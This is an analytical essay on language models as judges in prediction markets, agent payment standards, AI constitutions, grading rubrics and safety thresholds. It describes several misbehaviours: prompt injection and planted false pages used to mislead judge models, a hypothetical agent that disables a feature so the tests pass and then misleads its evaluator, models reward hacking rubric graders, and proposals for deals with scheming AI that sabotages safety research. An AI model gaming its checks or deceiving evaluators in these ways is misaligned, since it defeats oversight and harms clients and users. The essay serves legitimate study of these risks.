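The first two questions mean the same thing, so a judge that answered them differently would be unreliable. The third question means something different, but it is also a reasonable reading of the rules. A model that changes its answer for the third may be reasoning well, but then whoever writes the prompt has chosen how to read the rules and perhaps which side wins.

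A platform could test for the first kind of change before trading starts. It could write ten versions of a question that careful readers agree are equivalent, then give the model each version with the same invented facts. If the model answered Yes to seven and No to three, an author who wanted No could pick one of those three versions. Publishing the split would prevent this and show traders that the judge was unreliable on that point. The split would not show that 70% of people would say Yes, because all ten answers came from one model.

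### Text written to mislead the judge

Someone with a large position could also mislead a judge that reads the web, by planting a false report or by hiding instructions to the model in a page it is likely to find. The second method is called prompt injection. Allen and colleagues list prompt injection among the known attacks on AI systems that handle money, along with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the text a model learns from.

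Blockchain tools offer only partial protection because, as Allen and colleagues explain, an oracle can prove that a page came from a particular website but not that the page is true. Hall describes a market on control of territory in Ukraine that relied on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. A human judge could have made the same mistake. But if a model's name and prompt are public, an attacker can privately test false articles on it until one works, which a trader can't do with UMA's voters.

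False text can also appear without malicious intent. Polymarket's pages carry an AI-written news timeline, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* describes an entry that falsely announced that Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028. A model searching for news about that market could find the false claim on the market's own page.

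*Evidence Markets* (2026) instead has traders submit the evidence, and a model settles the market from it. This could have helped with the Glen Powell question, since anyone holding Yes would have gladly supplied an article. But everyone who submits evidence has a reason to mislead, so the design makes them put up stakes they can lose. It works best if someone on the other side is watching and has enough money at risk to make replying worthwhile.

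### The case for hiring a model

Hall proposes that each market name its model and prompt before trading begins and record both on the blockchain. Traders who dislike the judge can avoid the market. After the event, the model runs with that prompt, and its answer determines the payout.

The main attraction of using a model as a judge is that it has no bets and nobody can bribe it, but the people around it may have bets. A market's author could privately try several prompts, choose one that gives an odd result in a plausible situation, and buy the side it favours, much as market authors on Augur could profit from a hidden flaw. A standard prompt for all markets would make this harder. Models can also have biases, including a preference for text they generated.

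A model can also give reasons, which UMA's votes lack. Kota could identify the mistake about "Star" because the model had explained its reading. Written reasons give the losing side something specific to challenge, but they don't guarantee a sound decision, since the models in Kota's test also gave coherent reasons for wrong answers. A model also may not have reached its answer the way it describes.

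Language models are cheap to use as judges. Kota puts the cost of UMA's bot at about half a cent per question. By comparison, the forecaster in Bosse and colleagues' test needed 13 minutes, and a UMA vote takes days. But mistakes can cost far more than the judging. In a market that will pay out $1 million, each additional percentage point in the error rate sends an average of $10,000 to the wrong people.

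Perhaps the best argument for using a language model as the judge is that traders can question it in advance. Before buying a contract on peace between the United States and Iran, a trader could have asked the model about an imaginary deal that both governments announced by June 15 and signed on June 17. If the model answered No, everyone would have known that the signature mattered. UMA's voters can't give a binding answer to a question like that.

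This works only for events someone thinks of, and few people would have asked about a shared chess title. It also assumes the judge will answer the same way later. Bankless's *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, because the chips that run it may calculate in a slightly different order each time. A losing trader could run the judge again and get the opposite verdict.

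The developer EigenAI reports making a model's output repeatable with identical chips and modified software, which produced exactly the same output in all of 10,000 test runs. A platform would also have to save the web pages the model read, since a later search may return different ones. For long contracts, it would need a model it can run itself, because a supplier could withdraw its model before the deadline.

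Hall argues that a model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", because traders can allow for its known tendencies. That is a fair standard for a bet between strangers, but locking the prompt does not meet it when the market's rules conflict. Hall's example is a $6 million market on Venezuela's presidential election, after which the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and international observers alleged fraud. Traders disagreed over whether to follow official information or a consensus of credible reporting. A locked model would also have had to follow one or the other, and traders would have known which only if they had thought to test it beforehand.

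### Who uses model judges so far

Companies have been more cautious than these proposals. In July 2025 UMA's bot was still making recommendations without submitting them to the oracle. UMA says it wants AI to propose outcomes and humans to decide them. Chainlink has published a demonstration, *AI-Powered Prediction Market*, in which Google's Gemini settles bets automatically, but it warns developers not to use the code in a live product without their own audits.

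Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* (2026) announced in June that the company was building an oracle for subjective questions, such as whether a geopolitical event has occurred. The oracle will combine several data providers, AI models and the market's order-book data. Using order-book data could make the system circular in a dispute over wording, because traders would set the price by guessing what the oracle will decide, as they guessed what Kalshi would decide in the Cardi B market.

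## Agreements with AI agents

Blockchain developers are also building systems to judge whether an AI agent has done the job it was hired to do. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task largely by itself. The client describes the task in words and locks up the payment, and somebody later decides whether the work fits the description. An agent chooses what to do after reading the description, so it can look for the action that satisfies the wording with the least effort, whereas most traders in prediction markets can't affect the event they bet on.

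### Why a task description always has gaps

A complete contract would state what each side owes the other in every possible situation, and economists have long recognised that people can rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People fail to think of some cases, and leave out others because they would be expensive to write down or impossible for a court to check. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it once more is known.

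Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the rewards used to train AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. In one of their examples, a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't mention vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, because people read a contract together with the surrounding laws and customs. Lawyers call such unwritten conditions implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the stated reward.

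Language models have since learned much about those norms from human writing, so an agent hired today probably knows that vases matter. It may still ignore them if its reward depends on something else. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to base their pay on test scores.

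Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, argues that blockchain programs can make more agreements possible by making performance cheaper to verify and by committing people to payments in advance. This helps most when the blockchain can detect what happened, as with a transfer of money. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, treats agreement between people as a guide for AI behaviour. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, warn that AI agents with access to blockchain programs could cause new kinds of harm, and call for research on preventing it.

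### Who judges under the new standards

Two proposed Ethereum standards divide the work. ERC-8004, from August 2025, covers identity and trust. Its three public registries record who an agent is, what its clients say about it, and whether independent validators have checked its work (Singh 2026, *ERC-8004*). A validator might re-run the job with money at stake, check a cryptographic proof, or be a trusted judge (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*). Whoever requests a check also picks the validator, who posts a score from 0 to 100 (QuickNode, *ERC-8004 Validation Registry*). An agent's operator, the person or company running it, could therefore look for a lenient validator.

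The second standard, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), adds payment. Under the draft, published in February, the client describes a job, names an evaluator and deposits the money. Once the agent's operator submits the work, only the evaluator can approve or reject it. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger a full refund to the client. The draft provides for "no dispute resolution or arbitration", so nobody can appeal.

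Clients may name themselves as evaluators, so a dishonest client could take the work, reject it and recover the whole payment. Crapis and colleagues say that locking up the money protects the operator once work has started, but that is true only if the evaluator is independent.

An outside evaluator may instead favor approval. In the sample code published with the draft, the program deducts the evaluator's fee, a percentage of the payment, only after an approval. At 2%, the evaluator earns $40 for approving a $2,000 job and nothing for rejecting it. Platforms can have the same incentive. MARC's *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce* describes a version with a 1% platform fee on completed jobs, which would be $20 for the same job.

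The draft's sample code also differs from its text by omitting a safeguard. The text requires clients to state the price they expect when they deposit the money, which stops an operator from raising the price at the last moment. Without this check, if an operator raised the price from $2,000 to $2,500 just before the deposit, the program would take $2,500 from any client who had authorised it to withdraw that much.

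Developers have proposed ways to make evaluators more trustworthy. One contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8183* described a system in which evaluators stake money they can lose and a program assigns them partly at random so that clients can't choose them. Another contributor objected to making every rejection final.

GenLayer, a separate blockchain project, uses language models as judges and allows appeals. According to GenLayer's documentation, one validator runs the contract and proposes a result, then other validators run it with their own models and vote. Since models seldom produce identical text, a developer can have another model decide whether the validators' answers match. Anyone can appeal the result to a larger group of validators, and the decision in the last round is final. *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer* reports that a typical transaction takes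 about 100 seconds and becomes final after 30 minutes if nobody appeals.

GenLayer justifies its majority votes with Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem assumes that judges make mistakes independently, as does Schuh's calculation for Accord. GenLayer's Castellana, when asked what would happen if every validator chose the same model, replied that each query produces a different answer. But random variation doesn't remove a mistake that a model makes consistently, and even different models shared many mistakes in Kota's test.

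Some services avoid judging language. AgentChain's developers explain in the forum thread *ERC-8004* that when someone challenges a result, their system narrows the disagreement, round by round, to a single step of the computation. It takes 11 rounds to find that step among 4 billion. This process can prove that a program ran correctly, but not that it did what the client meant.

| System | Who judges | Who can appeal | Documented use |
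|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | A validator chosen by whoever requests the check | Depends on the validator | Over 45,000 agents registered in the first month |
| ERC-8183 | One evaluator, possibly the client | Nobody | Evaluators on test networks and at least one live project |
| GenLayer | Validators running language models | Anyone | Test networks and projects such as Atlas, which uses it to decide claims |
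| AgentChain | A program that checks one step | Anyone can challenge a result | Its developers say they have released it |

This evidence is limited. The registration figure from Everstake doesn't show how many agents had any work judged. One contributor to the forum thread said the live ERC-8183 project was the first they knew of. Another contributor announced an evaluator on a test network in April 2026. Atlas's documentation explains how its claims reach GenLayer but doesn't show whether the verdicts are good.

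UMA and Kleros could fill the same role, because an ERC-8183 evaluator can be a program that passes the question to them. Kleros is closer to this use, since its standard example is a dispute over a freelance website. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread also described an arrangement much like an optimistic oracle, in which payment goes through after a set time unless the client objects.

### One checkout bug and three judges

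Suppose an online shop hires an agent for $2,000 to "fix the checkout bug". Customers who enter a discount code get an error and can't pay. The agreement also requires the shop's automated tests to pass, and those tests place an order and check for errors. The agent disables discount codes, the tests pass, and its operator asks for the money.

The operator can argue that the bug was the error, that the error is gone, and that the agreed tests confirm this. The shop can reply that fixing a feature means making it work. A human programmer, like the person carrying boxes, would have understood this without a written term.

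Under an optimistic oracle with Polymarket's usual terms, the operator posts a $750 bond and proposes that the job is done. If nobody objects within two hours, the operator gets $2,000. The shop could easily miss the problem until customers complain a few days later. A longer window would give the shop more time to object, but it would also delay payment to honest operators.

If the shop notices in time, it can post $750 to challenge. Suppose the first challenge goes straight to a UMA vote. The shop saves $2,000 and gains $375 if it wins, and loses its $750 if it doesn't, so a challenge is worth making if the chance of winning is above 24%. On a $50 job with the same bond, the shop would need a 64% chance. Small jobs therefore need smaller bonds, which also make false claims cheaper.

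The voters would then have to read the shop's code or trust one side's account of it. Few would earn enough from voting to justify an hour of reading code. Voters could most easily agree that the tests passed, so the payments to them might favour the wrong answer even if nobody had tried to corrupt the vote.

Kleros could instead draw three jurors from a court for programmers. Suppose that checking the work takes each juror an hour worth $60, and that careful jurors choose the winning side 80% of the time and guessers 50%. With a $75 fee and a $150 deposit, the Kleros formula would leave a careful juror about $13 better off on average and a guesser about $10 worse off. The first panel would cost $225. One appeal would bring the total to $750 and a second to $1,875, nearly the price of the job.

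These jurors would probably agree that switching off a feature does not fix it. But on appeal, the case could reach a general court where fewer jurors can read code. A wager on the verdict, as in Schwartzbach's sales contract, would deter lying, but the operator may sincerely believe the bug is fixed.

A language model could judge the work for a few cents, but the outcome may depend on the wording of the prompt, as with the Zelensky question. The model should approve the work if it is prompted to check whether the tests pass, but reject it if prompted to check whether customers can pay with a discount code.

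The agent also writes much of what the model reads, including the code, its comments and the summary of the changes. It could, for example, describe the missing feature as a security measure. Using several models gives some protection. In a test described in the *ERC-8183* thread, two models confirmed a piece of work and a third found insufficient evidence, so the evaluator rejected it. Under the draft standard, an honest operator whose work was rejected this way would get nothing and could not appeal.

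Since a wrong decision misdirects $2,000, a jury that costs $225 is worth the extra money only if it reduces the chance of error by at least 11 percentage points. For many jobs, changing the payment terms may work better than hiring a better judge. Suppose a real repair costs the operator $300 and disabling the feature costs $5. The shop holds back $500 for a month, and the operator receives it 90% of the time after a real repair but only 10% of the time after disabling the feature.

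| What the agent does | Average profit if passing the tests earns $2,000 | Average profit if the shop holds back $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs discount codes | $1,700 | $1,650 |
| Disables discount codes | $1,995 | $1,545 |

The figures are invented, but they follow Holmström and Milgrom's advice to weaken the reward for what is easy to measure. Somebody still has to judge the work after a month, but by then sales records will show whether anyone has used a discount code.

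### Paying an AI system to cooperate

Some researchers propose agreements that compensate the AI system itself. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers a system that secretly works against its developer but is too weak to take control. The developer would offer compensation if the system revealed how its goals conflict with the developer's and stopped sabotaging safety research. Because an AI system can't own property or sue, the money would go to a foundation whose trustees would represent the system's interests. Most of it would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

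In a small test of such agreements, *Making deals with AIs* (Finlinson and West, 2025) offered 14 models a share of $100 for reporting their own misalignment, running each model five times. Only two models, both from Google's Gemini family, claimed a reward. One reported, among other things, that its wish to earn the bounty was a subtle form of scheming. Finlinson and West accepted the reports as valid but minor, and spent the money as the models had asked, including on a donation to a research institute.

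This trial also had a wording problem. Claude Opus 4 admitted to possible mistakes and biases but called them "imperfections rather than intentional misalignment", so it did not claim any money. Finlinson and West suspected that companies had taught their models different definitions of "misalignment". A model with a broad definition could earn money for flaws that a model with a narrower definition also had but did not claim.

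Marginal Revolution's *The Strange, Strange World of Alignment Training* (2025) quotes a larger promise from an experiment with Anthropic's Claude. If Claude objected to its instructions, Anthropic's model welfare lead would have at least $2,000 to spend on Claude's interests. The researchers honoured the offer with donations, although adding money had little effect on how often Claude objected.

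In both trials, the judge either was the paying side or worked for it. Kalshi also judges its own markets, but its customers can sue or complain to a regulator. An AI developer has even more control, because it can alter the AI's memory and fake the messages that describe the deal. If the AI expects only a 25% chance of payment after it cooperates, a promise of $1 million is worth $250,000 to it. The developer could offer $4 million to compensate, but Stastny and colleagues point out that implausibly large offers are less credible.

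One way to limit the developer's control is to let human courts make the final decision. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, which develops an idea from the law professor Gabriel Weil, the company would sign contracts with several people the AI system trusts. They could sue if the company refused to pay, and would promise to spend any money as the system wished. A court would then have to decide whether the system had been "safe and useful", a phrase at least as open to argument as "suit". Those words would need a legal definition under the proposal, which does not settle how anyone would verify compliance.

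Stastny and colleagues would leave much of the judging to later AI models, which might detect sabotage that people missed. The same developer could still influence the verdict if it trained those models and kept the only records. An outside body could hold copies of the records from the start, and both sides could agree on the questions the future judge would answer. Trustees would also need access to the records because they can't assess a system's conduct from the developer's account alone.

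Other proposals address whether the AI system can believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests a publicly announced phrase that a company would attach only to messages it had checked for honesty, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* sets out a broader policy. These proposals could make an offer more believable, but they don't provide an independent judge.

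The developer also risks paying for cooperation it didn't get. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts possible purchases by how soon anyone could check them. A system can demonstrate a hidden ability at once, but people may need years to tell whether it did its best on safety research. A promise not to seize power is even harder to verify. The paper also warns that a system that knows enough about AI research to recognise a genuine offer probably also knows which of its work people can't check. The paper therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify quickly.

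### Where betting is a poor guide

A large betting market has many traders on each side, and any of them may notice a wrong proposal. In the checkout example, the shop has nobody else to challenge one on its behalf. But the legal methods that suit bets poorly work better here. Messages between the shop and the operator may show the purpose of the job, which would favour the shop. Reading unclear wording against its drafter would favour the operator, because the shop wrote the task.

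The evidence is also more private. Anyone could look at photographs of Zelensky's jacket, but the shop may not want hundreds of token holders to read its payment code. If the shop shows them only an extract, the operator can object that the shop left out something important. A small panel bound to secrecy would suit such a dispute better than a public vote, though outsiders would find the verdict harder to check.

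Clients and operators may deal with each other many times. In the example, the operator saves $295 by disabling the feature instead of repairing it. If the shop would otherwise have offered 20 more jobs with a profit of $300 each, the operator risks losing $6,000 to save $295. With public reputation records, the operator also risks losing business from other clients, but this is a deterrent only while taking a new identity costs more than keeping a bad record.

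Both sides can also agree to change the terms, whereas Polymarket's clarifications move money between traders without their consent. The shop could offer $300 more for working discount codes, or accept the partial fix for $1,200. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that renegotiation is also risky, because the original contract determines who can hold out for more. A shop that controls the evaluator could refuse to release the $2,000 until the agent did extra work for free.

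The draft ERC-8183 standard makes such compromises awkward. Once the operator has submitted the work, the program can only release the payment, less any fees, or return all of it to the client. The operator can't submit a corrected version under the same job, and the evaluator can't award $1,200. The two sides would have to cancel the job and open another, or settle the difference outside the program and trust each other to pay.

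## Written rules for AI systems and who interprets them

AI developers also write rules in ordinary language for how their models should behave in general. A constitution or model specification sets out principles for every conversation. A grading rubric lists what a good answer to a particular request should contain, so a grader can score a model's attempts during training. A safety threshold describes a dangerous ability that would call for stronger precautions.

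| Text | Who writes it | Who applies it | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution or specification | The developer, occasionally with public input | Language models, during training and testing | Outsiders can test a published text but can't appeal a reading |
| Grading rubric | Researchers, hired experts or another model | A grader model | Mainly the developer's own staff |
| Safety threshold | The developer | The developer | Outside testers and commentators, who can't overturn the decision |

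*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic in which models do most of the interpreting. One model answers a risky request, a copy criticises the answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the first model rewrites it. Later, a model uses a principle to choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains on those choices. In one project, about 1,000 American adults cast more than 38,000 votes to help choose the principles, but a model still interpreted the winning principles.

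To illustrate the risk, He and colleagues told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. After a passenger told it about a virus lockdown, GPT-4 decided to lock a couple in the lift for their own safety.

### How far judges disagree about the same rule

He and colleagues asked five models whether answers from 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules, which the researchers had adapted from the constitution Anthropic published in 2023. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share exceeded 85% for two rules, one of which required an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

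A panel can split this often even if its members usually agree. If each of five judges independently departs from the common reading 13% of the time, all five agree in only about half of the cases. Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers adapted the rules. For example, Anthropic asked which of two answers better supported freedom, while the adapted rule required every answer to support it. A judge comparing two soup recipes can call them a tie, but it is hard to say whether either one supports freedom.

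Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly, usually reduced disagreement on the five most contested rules. Rewording also reduced disagreement, which He and colleagues scored from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (an even split). Changing "minimize long-term risks for humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" cut the score from 0.337 to 0.016. But this test used one model imitating twelve interpreters, so different models might still disagree.

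Revising a rule to make it clearer may also make it less demanding. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, while its replacement only forbade promoting or condoning it. An answer that gives a soup recipe clearly satisfies the replacement but may not satisfy the original. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts between rules. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two values and had twelve models answer them. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. They took a wide spread in a request's scores as a possible sign of a problem in the rules.

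They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. All five broke it on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Sometimes no answer could comply, because the specification required models both to assume good intentions and to withhold risky information. It also had gaps. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused and only some suggested safer alternatives, but all the answers complied.

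The three models that judged compliance also disagreed, with each pair agreeing on 68% to 77% of answers. The pair that agreed least would have agreed about half the time by chance, given how often each found fault. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while another thought the omissions made it inaccurate. Like traders in the Zelensky suit market, both judges could cite the text. Because Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to cause conflict, their results do not show how often the specification fails in ordinary use.

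Later work found similar problems in how models combine rules. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, used lists of principles to choose between pairs of answers. They did this in two ways, by giving a model the whole list and by applying each principle separately and counting the votes. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, because the lists did not specify which principle should prevail.

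*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a simplified version of OpenAI's specification with 57 rules. The models were more lenient when given all the rules together than when given one at a time. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given the full list.

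The verdict on the whole list conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Part of this increase comes simply from having more rules. A judge that wrongly finds a violation 1% of the time on each rule would find at least one violation in 44% of conversations that broke none of the 57. But Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts rule by rule, and found significant shifts for at least 65% of the rules in every model, almost always towards leniency.

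Some of that leniency may be reasonable, since lawyers also read provisions together, and a rule to be thorough should soften a rule to be concise. Leniency is more worrying when a rule is meant to be absolute, such as staying within an agreed scope of autonomy. Training a model to be consistent worked better than making the models judge every rule before giving an overall verdict, which reduced the conflicts for three of them but increased them for two.

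A single judge can also hide the ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that answered without qualification that installing a trampoline counted as landscaping but gave the opposite answer to other prompts.

Longer rules can help models more than people. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compared one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with detailed documents that specified how to label many borderline cases. With the one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations. The detailed versions cut this to under 3 for the strongest models. But three people applying the detailed definition of non-violent crime failed to agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models.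 Rules this long on a betting platform might make a model's verdicts more consistent while leaving more traders confused about what they had bought.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hall and Paschal, who had a language model score prediction-market contracts for clarity. The scores predicted later disputes with an AUC of about 0.75, close to the 0.78 that Mahrous and Di Pietro achieved with other features. This is further evidence that wording matters.

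Dong and colleagues propose a measure that would work for any kind of rule. They ask many raters whether a rule permits each of a set of cases. If a share x of them answer yes, the score for that case is

4x(1 − x)

which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. A 90–10 split scores 0.36. A platform could use such a test on a draft contract and a developer could use it on a draft constitution, though both would have to think of the right cases first.

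### Learning to satisfy the grader

A trader looks for loopholes by reading the market's rules, but a model in training can learn to exploit a loophole in its grading rubric without anyone looking for it. The model often never sees the rubric. It produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the grader's work. With a weak grader, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders' most common mistake was to give credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The Iran peace contract also had two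 requirements, an end to the fighting and a signature, and UMA's voters may have made a similar mistake.

Even an accurate grader can reward bad answers if the rubric simply adds up points. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted items, one of which is telling the patient to go to hospital. An answer that omits this advice loses one point but can gain three by adding reminders to rest, drink water and keep notes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on doctor-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

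The researchers then grouped related items so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every item and avoided serious failures, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. The trained model still did worse on the doctors' criteria than before any training.

Models can also learn to persuade the grader. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric even when they lacked the required explanation.

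The betting record may understate this problem for AI training, which repeats the test far more often. A Polymarket contract settles only once, and somebody has to notice its loophole in time. The medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* produced 153,600 graded answers over 300 training steps, which would be more than three million verdicts at 20 criteria per answer. A grading error that affects one answer in 1,000 would occur about 150 times, giving training many chances to reinforce it.

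But developers can also rewrite a rubric and train again without taking money from anyone who relied on the old version. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training starts, and cites another method that leaves out random criteria at each step so that the test keeps changing. Polymarket couldn't reasonably change a contract's terms at random while people were trading it.

### Judges that favour their own answers

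Unlike some of UMA's voters, language models have no bets to protect, but they often rate their own work too highly. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from American doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. All eight favoured their own answers, and revealing the names reduced the bias only slightly.

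Self-preference bias persists even when a program can check the right answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether code passed specific tests. GPT-5 made few mistakes overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. In a separate test of instruction-following, a majority vote of five models from different companies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

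*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no clear self-preference under a fixed rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers averaged 0.874 when Luna graded them and 0.861 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Sonnet's answers averaged 0.886 when Luna graded them and 0.864 when Sonnet did, so Luna scored both sets slightly higher. With only two models, this is weaker evidence than the results from Ansari and colleagues, but it suggests that the bias depends on the task and the rubric.

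Comparing AI judges with UMA's voters is misleading because a voter may be protecting a bet, while a model may simply prefer a familiar style. Developers can address the model's bias by assigning a judge from another company, since they know which model wrote each answer. UMA can't do the same because its voters are anonymous.

### A company ruling on its own threshold

Companies that judge their own models have a commercial interest in the result. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable is open to all users and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

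The lower threshold concerns help with known kinds of weapon. The higher one concerns novel weapons, and depends mainly on whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to design and deploy one. Anthropic ran automated tests and trials with people on the previous version, Mythos 5.1, and concluded that it could not replace that expertise. The assessment also considered whether a model could "meaningfully" speed up expert researchers, a word as open to argument as "suit".

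The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety reports, agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. A correct judgment about one model therefore gives little assurance about the next.

Anthropic had also changed the threshold a few months earlier. In June, Anthropic (2026) said its judgment on Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and another for automating AI research. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher biology threshold.

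This resembles Polymarket's note on the Strategy bitcoin sale, which changed the terms when the outcome was already in question. Given the timing, the company could have changed the threshold because it was about to cross it, or clarified it because staff had found it hard to apply. Outside experts could check whether the change affected the result by judging the same model under the old and new wording.

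The comparison with prediction markets is weakest when it comes to who would challenge a decision. Losing traders on Polymarket can gain money by disputing a resolution, but nobody holds a share that pays out if Mythos has crossed a threshold, and outsiders have much less evidence than Anthropic. If the company is wrong, the harm may fall on people who never used the model. A disaster would also badly damage Anthropic, which gives it reason to be careful.

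Customers have an immediate reason to complain when an AI system is too cautious. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that after launch Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because the safeguards had been stopping legitimate work. It continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may have been right, but people who would have preferred stricter safeguards had no blocked requests to point to.

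### What outside checks have achieved

Anthropic has let outside organisations test some models before release. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of its evaluations, the research groups METR and Epoch AI tested an earlier model, Mythos Preview, under severe time limits. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights from an unpublished machine learning project, while an older model had found two. METR also reported on the abilities of Mythos 5.2. Such tests give Anthropic outside evidence, but the company still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

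Publishing reasons has made criticism easier. Outside readers of the report on Mythos 5.1 could see how heavily the biology judgment relied on labour-intensive trials with people, which are hard to repeat for every new model. But a company also chooses what to leave out. The August report included changes to Anthropic's rules on redactions.

That report also included Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models are misaligned. A model may notice errors that staff missed, but the studies of self-preference are a reason not to treat its approval as independent.

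Outsiders can test models against published specifications without the developer's permission. *SpecEval* (2025) did this for 16 models from six developers, using language models to write the test questions and judge the answers. This makes large tests practical, but it relies on language models to interpret the rules, and they often disagree about what the rules mean.
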